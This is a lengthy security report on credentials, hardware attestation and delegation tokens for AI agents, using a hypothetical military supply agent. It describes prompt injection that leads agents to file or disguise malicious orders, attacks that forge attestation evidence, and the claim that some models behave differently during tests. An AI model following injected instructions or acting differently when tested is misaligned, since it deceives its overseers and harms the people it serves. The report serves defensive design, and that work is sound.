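A hardware chip prevents the copying, but the intruder can still ask the chip to sign proofs. The database then receives a genuine token and a valid proof from the agent's usual address. The intruder has to stay on the server to continue, which gives defenders more chances to notice and lets them end the attack by taking the server offline. Before losing access, though, the intruder could sign a stock of proofs with future timestamps. DPoP can counter this by having the service send the agent a random value that the next proof must contain.

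Key-bound tokens might not have stopped the Drift intruders if the matching keys had been ordinary files in the cloud account they entered.

Galluzzo and Regenscheid say their measures are not a complete defence against malware, compromised machines or insiders. They advise services to check more than the token, such as the device, the location and the speed of requests. An intruder on the token owner's server can pass the device and location checks. Storing keys in hardware and tying them to measured software can make such an intrusion harder, if the chip refuses to use a key after someone alters the software.

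The danger is greater when an agent runs on a person's computer under that person's account. NIST notes that such an agent can act as the user and often relies on credentials in local files. In its post, NIST suggests running the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer that limits what it can reach. That protects the user's files from the agent but does not by itself protect the agent's key from someone who controls the whole computer.

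### Old systems and ships out of contact

Many government systems are decades old, and some cannot read tokens. Agencies often put a translating program in front of such a system. The program accepts a modern token, then logs in using a method the old system supports. Galluzzo and Regenscheid warn that these programs add complexity and possible weaknesses.

If the base's ordering system needed a translating program, the program could check the supply agent's key-bound token and then log in with a fixed password. The password would then be the credential worth stealing, because an intruder already on the network could use it to log in to the ordering system directly, unless the system accepted connections only from the translating program's machine. The key-bound token would give some protection between the agent and the translating program, but the base would still need to replace the password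 regularly and guard the machine that stores it.

Short lifetimes also put more work on the issuer. If 100,000 agents ran continuously with one-hour tokens, they would need about 28 renewals a second in total, and five-minute tokens would raise that to about 333. Modern servers can handle this, but if the issuer failed, every agent would stop within five minutes. CISA's *Securing Core Cloud Identity Infrastructure* also mentions access restrictions and slower performance as drawbacks of secure hardware for the issuer's keys.

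Poor connections make it harder to choose a token lifetime. Suppose the supply agent runs on a ship and gets its tokens from an issuer ashore. When the satellite link drops, an agent with one-hour tokens will stop within the hour, even if the stock database is on the same ship. Eight-hour tokens would keep it working through most short interruptions, but a thief could make up to 14,400 calls with a stolen token at the usual pace.

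The draft lets agencies adjust token lifetimes to account for other safeguards, including registered devices and key-bound tokens. An eight-hour token that works only with a key in a ship's hardware may well be safer than a one-hour bearer token.

The ship could also carry its own token issuer. Systems elsewhere in the fleet should reject tokens signed with the ship's key, in line with NIST's advice to give each signing key the narrowest sensible scope. The ship would need trained staff and secure hardware for the issuer. It would also need accurate clocks, because a system whose clock is wrong may reject valid tokens or accept expired ones.

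A local issuer would keep the agent working. But headquarters still could not revoke a stolen credential on board until the link returned, so someone on the ship would need the authority to cut off the agent.

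## Proving what software is running: SPIFFE and hardware attestation

A key-bound token protects the supply agent only while the agent's private key stays secret. Someone has to put that key on the agent's server, and copies are easily left behind in installation scripts, backups and configuration files. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open standard that lets a program obtain a credential without a stored secret. The issuer checks which program is running and on which machine, then gives the program a short-lived certificate. *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* (Vega, 2020) traces the design to internal systems built by Google, Facebook and Netflix.

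### How a program gets a SPIFFE certificate

A SPIFFE identity is a name with two parts. The trust domain names the organisation or environment that vouches for the program, and the path identifies the program within it. SPIRE, the software that implements the standard, has a central server that issues identities and a small local service on every machine. Its developers call the local service an agent, but it is not an AI agent.

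The supply agent would get its certificate in five steps, based on SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts*:

1. An administrator registers the supply agent with the central server and lists the conditions a program must meet to receive that identity. It might have to run on a certain machine, under a certain user account and from a certain file location.
2. When the machine starts, its local service proves to the central server which machine it is on. A rented cloud machine can present an identity document from the cloud company. A machine on the base could use a private key in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip attached to the machine.
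3. The central server tells the local service which identities programs on that machine may hold. The local service creates the keys, and the central server signs a certificate for each identity.
4. The supply agent starts and asks the local service for its identity. It doesn't present a password or key.
5. The local service asks the operating system which program is calling, under which account and from where. If the answers meet the registered conditions, it hands over the certificate and the matching private key.

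The certificate lasts an hour by default, and the local service supplies a new one before it expires. The private key never crosses the network.

When the supply agent connects to the stock database, each presents its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. Each also checks the other's certificate against the trust domain's public keys, which the local service supplied. The database can then verify that the caller is the supply agent, and an intruder can't set up a false database to collect the agent's queries.

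SPIFFE identities can also be signed tokens, but Vega advises using certificates where possible, because an intruder who captures a token can replay it.

### What SPIRE does and doesn't stop

A thief who copied the server's disk last month would have no working key today. Even with a copy of the live key, the thief could use it for an hour at most and could not renew it from another machine, because the central server has not approved that machine to hold the supply agent's identity.

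An intruder on the agent's own server is more likely to succeed. If the only registered condition is a user account, any program running under that account can obtain the certificate. Malicious software like the Nx code of 2025 might therefore obtain it. Also requiring a specific file location, or the exact software image the program started from, makes this harder. But the local service relies on information from the operating system, and an intruder who controls the operating system can falsify it.

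The central server is an even better target. According to Vega, an attacker who compromises its database could register their own program or add their own keys to the list that other programs trust. Vega suggests using several small trust domains instead of one large one to limit the damage from a stolen signing key. The Cyber Safety Review Board similarly recommends separate keys for separate customers.

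SPIRE servers can also form a hierarchy, in which lower servers keep working when the top one is unavailable. A ship's own issuer could be one of the lower servers and keep working without the top one, at least until its signing certificate expired.

Each domain has to decide how far to trust the others. SPIFFE warns that an administrator in one domain is not automatically an administrator in another, and that a compromised domain could falsely report that it had authenticated any user. An allied navy's issuer could reasonably vouch for the navy's own ordering software, but a US base should be much slower to accept that issuer's word that an American officer had logged in.

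SPIRE also leaves permissions to other software. It can establish that the caller is the supply agent, but the ordering system still needs its own rule on how many pumps the agent may move. An old system that accepts only passwords needs a separate password store, which the agent could log in to with its SPIFFE certificate.

SPIFFE is fairly mature. Otsuka and colleagues assessed ten standards, regulations and guidelines for agent identity and rated only SPIFFE, which they grouped with a related effort, as ready for production. The users Vega cites are all commercial, including Uber, Square and Bloomberg. SPIRE can work under an existing certificate authority, so it might fit under the Defense Department's, which already issues certificates to programs. The department would have to decide whether a program's sponsor could approve a registration rule once and then let software issue the certificates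 every hour.

### Measuring a machine as it starts

Hardware attestation can detect an altered operating system by using measurements. A measurement is a hash, a short value calculated from a file's contents. Changing even one character of the file produces a different hash.

The measuring begins with code in read-only memory, which an intruder cannot easily change. That code measures the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system, before running it. The bootloader then measures the core of the operating system, which can in turn measure the supply agent. A TPM combines the results in a register:

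new value = hash(old value followed by new measurement)

Software can add a measurement to the register but cannot remove one without restarting the machine, so a tampered bootloader cannot erase the record of itself. The final value depends on every component and the order in which they started.

To check the machine, a separate service sends it a random number. The TPM signs that number together with the register's value, using a key that stays in the chip. The service checks the signature and compares the value with an approved one. Because the random number is new each time, an intruder cannot replay evidence recorded before the tampering.

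*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, provides standard names for the parties in remote attestation. The Internet Engineering Task Force published it as RFC 9334.

| Role | Task | In the supply agent's case |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The agent's server, including its TPM |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware that signs the evidence | The chip's manufacturer |
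| Reference Value Provider | Supplies the approved measurements | The agent's developer |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence and gives a result | A checking service on the base |
| Relying Party | Uses the result to decide on access | The stock database |

The result can reach the database in two ways. In the passport model, the agent's server gets a result from the Verifier and shows it to each system it uses. In the background-check model, the agent's server sends its evidence to the database, which forwards it to the Verifier. A background check gives the database a current answer but fails whenever the Verifier is out of reach, so a ship might prefer passports. However, a passport can be out of date, and a thief could use a stolen copy unless it works only with the agent's key.

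The database checks the Verifier's signature to confirm that a result is genuine. Anyone who stole the Verifier's signing key could therefore approve any machine, much as Storm-0558 used Microsoft's key to log in as any user.

Attestation also complicates maintenance. Every software update changes the measurements, so the base has to approve the new values before it installs the update. If a technician applied an urgent patch before anyone updated the list of approved values, the database would lock out the real supply agent. Birkholz and colleagues mention reduced access as an alternative to a complete block. For example, the base could let an unrecognised version read stock records but not file orders.

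Measuring software at start-up does not detect later changes to it. If an intruder exploits a flaw in the running agent and alters it in memory, the register that holds the measurement stays the same.

### Shielding the agent from its host

Many agents run on virtual machines, which are software-based computers that share a physical server. Whoever controls that server can normally read a virtual machine's memory, including any private keys. In confidential computing, the processor encrypts the memory so that the server's own software cannot read it. Intel's version for virtual machines is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

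The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), an industry paper, combines hardware attestation with SPIFFE. The agent creates its key pair inside the protected machine. The processor produces evidence that ties the public key to measurements of the software, and a service checks that evidence and issues a short-lived SPIFFE certificate or token. If the supply agent worked this way, its key would never sit in a readable file, and an intruder with a cloud administrator's login should not be able to copy it. The coalition recommends hardware-backed identities for agents that are both highly capable and high-risk.

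The AI model usually runs on graphics chips, which need their own protection. According to Nvidia's *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), the graphics chip attaches to a confidential virtual machine, and data passes between them in encrypted form through a staging area. The extra copying and encryption take some time. The processor and the graphics chip produce separate attestation evidence. Intel offers a service that checks the processor's evidence itself and sends the graphics chip's evidence to Nvidia's service.

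The protection for graphics chips has gaps. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study, found that Nvidia's system encrypts most of the data but not always the information that accompanies it. For example, it encrypts certain commands to the chip but not the records that organise their queue.

Attestation can also protect the model from theft. In one example from Birkholz and colleagues, a manufacturer stores an encrypted model on a device and releases the decryption key only after the device passes attestation. An AI company that supplied a model to a classified network could do the same, so that someone who copied the files to another machine could not run the model.

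However, an agent often calls a model on somebody else's servers. Evidence from the supply agent's own server would then cover the program that sends the orders but not the model that chooses them. The base would need separate evidence from the model's host.

### Which parts of an AI agent stay the same

The coalition distinguishes an agent's static attributes from its dynamic context. The static attributes include its code, model version, tools and configuration. A developer can list their fingerprints in a signed manifest, and software can compare the loaded files with the manifest when the agent starts. Large models take longer to check because their weights, the numbers that determine their behaviour, can fill hundreds of gigabytes.

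A manifest would reveal whether an intruder had replaced the approved model. The coalition warns that without a manifest, the agent would keep its credentials and continue operating under the new model. If the manifest check fails, the coalition wants the system to immediately block the agent's high-impact actions and start revoking its credentials.

A system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, is harder to measure. A fixed prompt has a stable fingerprint, but many agents build a new prompt for each conversation, adding the date, the user's name and notes from earlier work. The developer can measure the template but cannot approve every finished version in advance.

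Some agents, such as Ash in *Agents of Chaos*, can rewrite their own instructions. A measurement would have revealed the impostor's changes to Ash's files, but it would also have raised an alarm each time Ash wrote a harmless note. The base could avoid these false alarms by keeping the supply agent's notes in one file and its instructions in another that the agent cannot change.

The conversation, the retrieved records and the current task largely determine what the agent does next, but they change too often to have approved values. Otsuka and colleagues write that a SPIFFE identity "authenticates the container and not the content".

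### A genuine agent can still do an intruder's work

Attestation works best against agent impersonation. The intruders who stole Drift's tokens sent their queries from rented servers. If Salesforce had required evidence that each query came from Drift's approved software on an approved machine, the tokens alone would not have given them access.

Attestation does not help when an intruder poses as the officer and gives the real supply agent an order. The server, code and model all match their approved values, so the check passes. It also passes if the agent follows instructions hidden in a supplier's note.

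A tampered update could also pass attestation if intruders changed the agent's code at the contractor's office before the developer calculated the fingerprints. The base would then receive malicious software with a valid signature and matching measurements. Attestation confirms that the software is the approved version, but somebody still has to review that version before approving it.

Valid evidence may also come from a different machine than the one receiving the data. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden studied a way of adding attestation to encrypted connections, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). They found that an attacker could divert a connection to a compromised machine after the user's software had verified a legitimate server. They tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection,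 and none prevented this. The flaw affects products including the system Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp. If the supply agent reached its model over such a connection, it might verify a legitimate host and then send stock records to a compromised one.

### Cheap attacks on the hardware

In 2025, researchers published three attacks on confidential computing that require physical access to a server and use a device placed between the processor and the memory. The device for one attack, Battering RAM, cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, whose researchers developed the attack with the University of Birmingham. They found that it leaves no trace and suggested that data-centre maintenance staff could carry it out.

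Battering RAM and a similar attack, WireTap, worked only on an older type of memory, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. The third attack extended the threat to current servers. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a hobbyist could build the equipment for under $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000.

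Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from an Intel server, even though Intel's system rated that server as fully trusted and up to date. They could then sign false evidence for software running without protection. They also presented Nvidia evidence from a different computer as their own.

The attack exploits a trade-off in the design of the encryption. The processor always encrypts the same data at the same memory location in the same way, so someone watching the memory can recognise repeated values. An earlier Intel design for personal computers had stronger encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes. Intel weakened the encryption to protect up to a terabyte, which is space that large AI models need.

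Intel and AMD both replied that their products were never meant to withstand such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out any fix for the same reason. In its reply to the two earlier attacks, Intel (2025) recommended an extra protection on newer processors that helps against methods like Battering RAM. It also advised anyone relying on a server to check how well its owner physically protects it.

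That advice is reasonable for a guarded data centre, but many customers buy confidential computing so that they don't have to trust whoever runs the servers.

Newer attacks have weakened the makers' position further. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a small device that someone can install in minutes and use to forge Intel TDX evidence. Other researchers have forged AMD's evidence using only software. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack that does this by misdirecting traffic inside the server, and *Mior* (2026) reports another software attack that forges AMD's evidence. A third software attack, Skyfall, exposes data in AMD's protected machines but has not been used to forge evidence, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026).

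These software attacks require control of the host, but confidential computing is supposed to guard against a hostile host. Unlike the physical attacks, some may be fixable with updates. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* announces fixes for a flaw that lets an administrator misdirect traffic inside some recent servers.

The danger to a military network depends partly on which machines its Verifier accepts. If it accepts any up-to-date Intel server, an intruder could buy one, extract its key at home and use the key to forge evidence for a false supply agent, but would still have to get onto the network. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only listed processors in secure locations. A base that owns its servers could easily make such a list.

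A list gives less protection to a server in a vehicle or at a forward base, where an enemy might capture it. The base should remove a missing server from the list as soon as anyone reports the loss. If the server comes back, staff should replace it or give it new keys before trusting it again, because someone may have copied the old keys without leaving a trace.

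## Recording who authorised an agent's action: delegation tokens

Attestation can prove that the real supply agent filed an order, but not which officer asked for it. A delegation token names both the agent and the officer. In the example so far, the order carries only the agent's name, so an investigator has to look for the officer in the agent's conversation log. In other organisations, agents log in as the user, so the records name the user but leave out the agent.

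### One name or two on the order

Suppose the supply agent used the officer's login and filed an order at 2 a.m. to send spare parts to an unfamiliar address. The ordering system's log would list the officer as the person who filed it. *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (Darinor, 2026) describes a similar case, where a web page tricks an agent into exporting a customer list. The company's security logs show an employee making a permitted export, and no field records that software did it unattended.

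The officer could truthfully deny placing the order but would have little to support the denial. An officer who had placed a bad order could blame the agent. NIST warned in its August blog post that agents running under a user's account undermine non-repudiation, which means keeping records good enough that people can't plausibly deny what they did.

Standards writers call this arrangement impersonation, even though the user has agreed to it and no intruder is involved. South recommends replacing it with delegation. A simplified delegation token for the supply agent might look like this:

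```
{
  "iss":   "base-login-service",
  "aud":   "ordering-system",
  "sub":   "squadron-officer",
  "act":   { "sub": "supply-agent" },
  "scope": "file-transfer-orders",
  "exp":   "10:05"
}
```

The "sub" (subject) field names the person whose authority the agent is using, and the "act" (actor) field names the agent. The other fields give the issuer, the system the token is for, the scope and the expiry time. The issuer's signature covers every field, so the agent cannot swap in another officer's name.

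With both names on the 2 a.m. order, an investigator would know to start with the agent's conversation log and the records it had just read. The investigator could also pull up every order the agent had filed for anyone, or every order the officer had filed without it. The token would not show why the agent acted, because an order the officer asked the agent to file and one that came from a supplier's hidden instructions would carry the same two names.

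The ordering system can also use the names to decide whether to accept an order. For example, it could let the officer order ammunition in person but refuse the same order when it comes through the agent.

### Exchanging the officer's token for a new one

The "act" field comes from RFC 8693, a standard for token exchange that the IETF published in January 2020. Darinor thinks the developers of most agents have never heard of it. For the supply agent, an exchange would go like this:

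1. The officer logs in with a smart card. The issuer returns a token, which the officer's browser sends to the agent with the request for fuel pumps.
2. The agent sends the officer's token to the issuer, along with proof of its own identity. It asks for a token to file transfer orders.
3. The issuer checks both identities and decides whether this agent may act for this officer. The officer's token can include a field that names who is allowed to do so.
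4. The issuer signs a new token that names the officer and the agent, and sets its scope and expiry time.
5. The agent presents the new token to the ordering system, which checks it like any other token and logs both names.

The standard also allows the issuer to leave out the "act" field, which produces a token that names only the officer. A base could therefore install token exchange and still produce the old, misleading records.

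Used properly, the exchange makes the agent's private key less useful to a thief. In the original example, anyone with that key could get new tokens at any hour. If the ordering system accepts only tokens that name both the agent and an officer, the thief also needs an officer's valid token. An intruder who controls the agent's server could still collect those tokens as officers send them in, but would have to wait for an officer to log in.

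Token exchange might also suit the link between GenAI.mil and the War Data Platform. The issuer's signature would give the platform evidence that a particular user had logged in, so the platform would not have to rely on a powerful service account to identify the user correctly.

The method works best while the user is present. South's paper finds that existing OAuth standards work well when one organisation controls everything and the agent acts while the user waits, but may fall short when an agent works on its own for a long time or crosses between organisations. If the officer asks the agent to watch for fuel pumps all night, the officer's token may expire before any turn up. The base would then need a longer-lasting record of the officer's permission, and that record would also be worth stealing.

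Recording who authorised an action is harder still when several people share an agent. If three officers with different permissions discuss an order with the supply agent in one chat channel, it is unclear whose name belongs in the "sub" field. South's paper reports that no popular protocol supports an agent that serves a group this way.

### A chain of three agents

Suppose the supply agent finds six fuel pumps at a depot and asks a transport agent to get them to the base by Friday. The transport agent then asks a booking agent to reserve space on a flight. Ideally, each agent would get its own token, and each token would allow less than the one before:

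| Token holder | Person named | Agents named, latest first | What the token allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply agent | Officer | Supply | Transfer six fuel pumps and arrange transport |
| Transport agent | Officer | Transport, supply | Move six fuel pumps from one depot by Friday |
| Booking agent | Officer | Booking, transport, supply | Reserve one pallet space on one flight |

A thief who copied the booking agent's token could waste a pallet space but could not order parts. An investigator who found a strange booking could trace it to the officer.

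Current standards do not guarantee either result. RFC 8693 lets the issuer choose each new token's scope but does not require that scope to be narrower than the previous token's. South's paper lists this as an unsolved problem, because agents that hand tasks to other agents create complicated chains with no clear way to reduce authority at each step.

Most scopes are also too coarse to describe the job. The transport agent's scope might be "book-transport", with no mention of pumps, a depot or Friday. NIST's August post points to Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth that allows more exact permissions. The token could then specify the six pumps, but someone would have to decide which details matter for each kind of order and set up every system to check them.

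The list of agents, which the issuer records by placing one "act" field inside another, is weaker protection than it looks. Under RFC 8693, the receiving system must consider only the person and the latest agent when deciding whether to allow a request, and treat the earlier agents as background information. Darinor describes the result as "a delegation chain nobody enforces yet". An airfield that wanted to refuse requests that had passed through a contractor's agent would have to add its own rule.

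The record can also stop halfway, as when the transport agent logs in to the booking system with its own service account and the booking names only that agent. In October 2025, South's paper found a similar gap in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a popular standard for connecting AI models to tools and data. MCP had rules for how an agent logs in to the program that offers a tool, but no standard way for that program to log in to the service behind the tool, so developers often built their own. If a developer uses one fixed key for everybody, the record from that point on leaves out the officer's name and the original request for six pumps.

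WorkOS, which sells login software, considers delegation to a single agent workable today, but advises anyone whose system depends on deep chains of delegation to "expect to pioneer".

A specification called Transaction Tokens may eventually help. Its developers are looking for ways to carry the details of an authorisation along a chain of people and agents, so that authority shrinks as they pass it on, according to NIST's August post. The booking system could then check that the chain began with an order for six pumps. It would still have to reject any request that arrived without those details, or an agent could avoid the check by leaving them out.

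### Tokens that agents can only narrow

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compares several of the stricter designs that researchers have proposed. One of them, SAGA, separates permission to contact an agent from permission for each later request. On the base's network, the supply agent could have permission to contact the transport agent, while an agent that drafts award submissions would not. An intruder who took over the award agent could not contact the transport agent to have parts moved. An intruder who took over the supply agent could, but each request would still need its own authorisation. The services that receive the requests have to enforce these limits, and the design depends on reliable records of each agent's identity.

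Another design, CAPMAS, uses Macaroons, a type of token that anyone holding it can restrict further. Each new restriction changes the token's signature:

new signature = keyed hash(old signature, new restriction)

A keyed hash is a hash that only someone with the right key can calculate, and here the old signature serves as the key. The supply agent could add "only from this depot", calculate the new signature and pass the token on without the old signature. The transport agent could then add "only by Friday" in the same way. It could not remove the depot restriction, because it would need the old signature, which it cannot work out from the new one. The booking system starts from the issuer's secret key, repeats every step and checks that the result matches the token's signature.

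Agents can narrow a Macaroon's permissions without contacting the issuer, which would be useful on a ship with a poor connection. But any system that checks a Macaroon needs the secret key or has to ask a service that holds it. With ordinary signed tokens, the booking system needs only a public key, which a thief can't use to forge tokens.

Macaroons also do not check whether a restriction is sensible. CAPMAS chooses an agent's scope by comparing the meaning of the task with the available permissions, and Zhou and Zhang note that this choice may depend on a model. If the model mistakenly gives the booking agent permission to charter a whole aircraft, the macaroon will still be cryptographically valid and will grant that permission.

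Zhou and Zhang argue that researchers should test for mistakes of this kind by examining what unauthorised actions an agent could have taken, as well as what it did. A booking agent that reserves one pallet space would pass an ordinary test, even if its token also allowed it to charter the aircraft.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, sent NIST a related proposal, *Human-Anchored Intent-Bound Delegation for AI Agents* (2026). It would tie an agent's permissions to a purpose declared by a person, and signed records would link every agent in the chain back to that person. The booking system could then compare the request with the declared purpose. The purpose would still need precise wording, because "keep the squadron flying" could justify almost any order.

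### Withdrawing authority from the whole chain

Suppose someone discovers at 10:00 that the officer's login has been stolen, just after the supply agent received a five-minute token. If one issuer handles every exchange, it can refuse to create more tokens from that login, and the last one expires within five minutes.

If each agent uses a different issuer and the issuers do not tell one another about the theft, the delay can grow. Suppose the supply agent's token lasts until 10:05. Just before then, the transport agent exchanges it for a token that lasts until 10:10. Just before that one expires, the booking agent exchanges it for a token that lasts until 10:15. A rule that no new token may outlast the one it came from would prevent this, because all three would then expire by 10:05.

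Revocation is also awkward when many people share an agent. If the transport agent is arranging shipments for forty officers, blocking it would stop all their shipments. VERA, another design in Zhou and Zhang's survey, treats permissions as a network of links and lets an administrator cut one link at a time. A shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent line of authorisation to it is still valid.

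In the example, the base could revoke the access delegated through the stolen login without affecting the other 39 officers' shipments. Each booking would also have to record which officer it was for. Otherwise, the transport agent might complete the thief's shipment using access it still had from another officer.

Cancelling authority does not undo what the agents have already done. Zhou and Zhang point out that a second agent may keep working after the first has changed its plan, and may still hold data it can no longer request. The base would have to find and cancel the flight booking separately. If every agent in the chain had recorded the same order number, staff could search each system for that number.

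### NIST's project is still at the planning stage

Booth and colleagues raise many of these problems as questions in a concept paper published in February 2026. They ask how to handle an agent that acts on someone's behalf, how to tie its identity to that of the person who approves an action, and how to keep logs that nobody can secretly alter. They propose that NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) use commercial products to build working examples of agent logins and publish a guide to them.

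They also ask how sensitive data becomes when an agent combines it from several sources, and whether the user may see the result. Olness raised the same concern about the Pentagon's unclassified data. A delegation token would not settle this, because the user it names may have permission to see each record separately.

The project would begin with agents inside a single organisation and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. That suits a base that runs all its own agents, but may be less helpful for a chain that includes an ally's or a contractor's agents. WorkOS describes long chains of agents as a problem that NIST has flagged as open, but the concept paper does not mention them. NIST discussed them later, in its August post.

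The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the summary of a conference talk on 10 November. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in NIST's blog series on agent identity, appeared on 27 October.

The demonstration was still only planned at the time of Galluzzo's talk. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists its status as "Soliciting Comments" (SI is "super intelligence", the page's new term for AI). NCCoE has released a summary of the responses and now accepts comments with no fixed deadline. A base that wanted delegation tokens today would have to work out much of the design with its suppliers.

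### A thief can get a genuine delegation

Delegation tokens stop an agent from passing as its user. An intruder can still pass as the officer, so the tokens do not fully prevent impersonation, although they are sometimes presented as a cure for it.

Suppose a thief copies the token from the officer's browser and asks the supply agent for sixty fuel pumps. The agent sends the issuer the officer's token and proof of its own identity. Both are genuine, so the issuer signs a new token that names the officer and the agent. The ordering system accepts the new token, and every agent further down the chain copies the officer's name into its own records.

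Persona (2026), which sells identity checks, warns that if nobody reliably verifies the person at the moment of delegation, everything afterwards "rests on an assumption that may be wrong". The company would profit from more checks, but the point is sound. A false delegation record might be more convincing than the old kind of false record, because it seems to show that the officer deliberately gave the agent permission.

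Even a key-bound token would not help if the thief controlled the officer's computer or if the officer walked away from an unlocked screen.

### A signature for one exact order

For an order that could do serious harm, the base can ask the officer to sign the order itself. The ordering system would write out the details in a fixed format: six fuel pumps, the part number, the depot, the delivery address, the deadline and a new order number. The officer would read them, put the smart card in the reader and type the PIN. The card would then sign a hash of that text, and the ordering system would check the signature before releasing the order.

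The result is a permit for one transaction. If the thief changes the quantity from six to sixty or substitutes another address, the hash changes and the signature no longer matches. If the thief resubmits the signed order, the ordering system rejects it because its number has already been used. This check also stops the agent from accidentally ordering the pumps twice if it loses its connection and does not know whether the first attempt worked.

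SUDP, another design that Zhou and Zhang describe, takes a similar approach. It ties the user's approval to a standard description of one operation. A separate program, the custodian, holds the credentials, checks the approval and carries out the matching operation. The agent therefore has no password or key of its own that would let it do anything else. This protects the ordering system only if every order goes through the custodian. A thief could bypass the custodian by using an old account that can still file orders directly.

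The officer's signature on the order protects against more than a stolen browser token. A thief with the agent's private key cannot forge it. Neither can someone with the issuer's signing key, as long as the ordering system checks the officer's card certificate directly instead of relying on the issuer to confirm the approval. A second officer's approval through the ordinary login would not have this advantage.

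The officer may also notice signs of prompt injection, such as a strange delivery address. The ordering system, rather than the agent, should write the description from the order's actual fields, because hidden instructions could lead the agent to describe a harmless order and file a different one.

The main weakness is that a smart card has no display, so malicious software on the officer's computer could show an order for six pumps but have the card sign one for sixty. If the officer left the card in the reader after typing the PIN, the software might be able to request signatures without showing the officer anything. For the most dangerous orders, the officer could read and sign the order on a separate device, or a second officer could sign the same text on another machine.

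### What the signatures cost in speed

The calculation on the card takes very little time, so most of the delay comes from the person. At one order every two seconds, the supply agent could file 1,800 orders an hour. An officer who spent 30 seconds reading and signing each one could approve 120 an hour, so the agent would work at a fifteenth of its normal speed. People who face that many requests also tend to stop reading them.

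If only one order in a hundred needed a signature, the officer would sign 18 an hour, which would take nine minutes. The other orders would go through at full speed. The base would have to choose which orders need a signature, perhaps all those for ammunition, to a new delivery address or above a certain size.

A thief who knew the limit could split a large order into many small ones. To counter this, the ordering system could add up each day's orders. Bounded Agents, another design in the survey, tracks an agent's history and budgets and rejects forbidden combinations of actions. According to Zhou and Zhang, its guarantee assumes that the system makes these decisions one at a time. If the officer's daily limit allows six more pumps and two orders for six arrive together, a system that checks both before recording either could approve all twelve.

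The officer could also sign a plan in advance. NIST's August post mentions "flight plans", in which a user approves a series of an agent's actions together, as a possible way to reduce approval requests. A signed plan might allow up to six pumps from any of three depots, so that if one depot ran out, the agent could switch to another without going back to the officer. But a thief who captured the agent could also choose among the three depots, so the plan should fix the delivery address and the total.

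The longest delays will come when nobody is available to sign. An urgent order at 2 a.m. could wait five hours for the signing officer to wake up, unless a duty officer has authority to approve it. Losing the satellite link doesn't have to add to the wait if the officer and the ordering system are on the same ship, because the system can check the signature with a public key it already holds.

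## The Five Eyes guidance and the dispute over agents as service accounts

The Five Eyes is an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies in the alliance advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks for now. A supply agent that can order ammunition goes beyond that advice. The agencies also suggest looking for a simpler solution first, such as dropping a repetitive task that has little value.

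One of those partners, the National Security Agency, is part of the Defense Department. The NSA (2026) announced the guidance on 30 April. The next day, the department said it would bring commercial AI onto its classified networks.

### Separate identities and repeated checks

The agencies want every agent to have its own identity, backed by its own keys or certificate. An organisation should keep a register of approved agents, compare it regularly with the agents that are running, and refuse any agent or key that isn't on it. If a developer left an unregistered test copy of the supply agent running, the stock database would then reject it.

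An agent should have only the permissions its task requires, and a central service should check them at every request. The agencies recommend temporary credentials for powerful actions, issued only when the agent needs them. No agent should be able to change its own permissions.

One of their hypothetical examples shows the danger of checking permissions only at start-up. An organisation uses an agent to sort customer support tickets and look up account details. It adds a scheduling tool from another supplier and gives the tool broad access without a thorough review. An intruder takes over the tool. The agent still relies on permission decisions it stored earlier, so the intruder can use sensitive account functions that should have required a new check. The billing and refund agents are poorly separated from the first agent, so the intruder moves on to them, takes data and manipulates payments.

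Stored decisions would also delay a base's response to a theft, much as unexpired tokens do.

### The case for caution and the case for speed

Taken literally, the agencies' advice would rule out much of the work with sensitive data that GenAI.mil is meant for. An agent that drafts award submissions might count as low-risk, but one that looks up which microcircuits failed a test probably would not. But the agencies also describe low-risk tasks as a starting point and recommend giving agents more access and independence in stages, which could eventually allow a supply agent.

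The agencies urge caution mainly because nobody can test agents reliably yet. Small changes in wording can alter a test's result, and tests cover only part of what an agent will meet in real use. Some models also behave differently during tests. A base could therefore test the supply agent for months and still misjudge it. The agencies advise organisations to put resilience and the ability to reverse mistakes ahead of efficiency.

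The Pentagon has put more weight on the risk of adopting AI too slowly. A speaker quoted by AFCEA urged leaders to find ways to make AI useful rather than start from "No, this is not possible", and praised the Pentagon's agent-building tool. The department's AI office also has a project, Enterprise Agents, to develop agents for business workflows, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026).

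Delay has drawbacks. A squadron may wait longer for parts while a planner checks several databases by hand. Staff without an approved agent may use an unapproved one, which defenders can't monitor. An organisation that has run thousands of simple agents should also know more about how they fail, if it records the failures.

The risk depends more on what agents can access than on how many there are, so the Pentagon could keep encouraging staff to build them but be much slower to let them change records or file orders.

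### Should an agent have an ordinary service account?

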